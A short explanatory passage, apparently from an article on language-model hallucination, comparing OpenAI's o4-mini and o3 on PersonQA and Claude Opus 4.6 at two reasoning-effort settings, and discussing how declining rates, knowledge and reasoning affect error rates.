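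OpenAI's o4-mini attempted fewer questions about people than the larger o3 but got more of them wrong, which OpenAI attributes to the smaller model's more limited knowledge of the world. A higher error rate can therefore mean that a model is less cautious, that it knows less, or both.

Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of PersonQA, so it is unclear how obscure the people in it are. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because all three models reason before answering.

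*Beyond Questions* compares Claude Opus 4.6 at two effort settings, a newer test that comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. With more reasoning, the model declined less often and recalled more of the reference facts, but a larger share of its claims lacked support. The model may have stored some of the additional facts but been unable to recall them without reasoning, as Calderon and colleagues' results would suggest.
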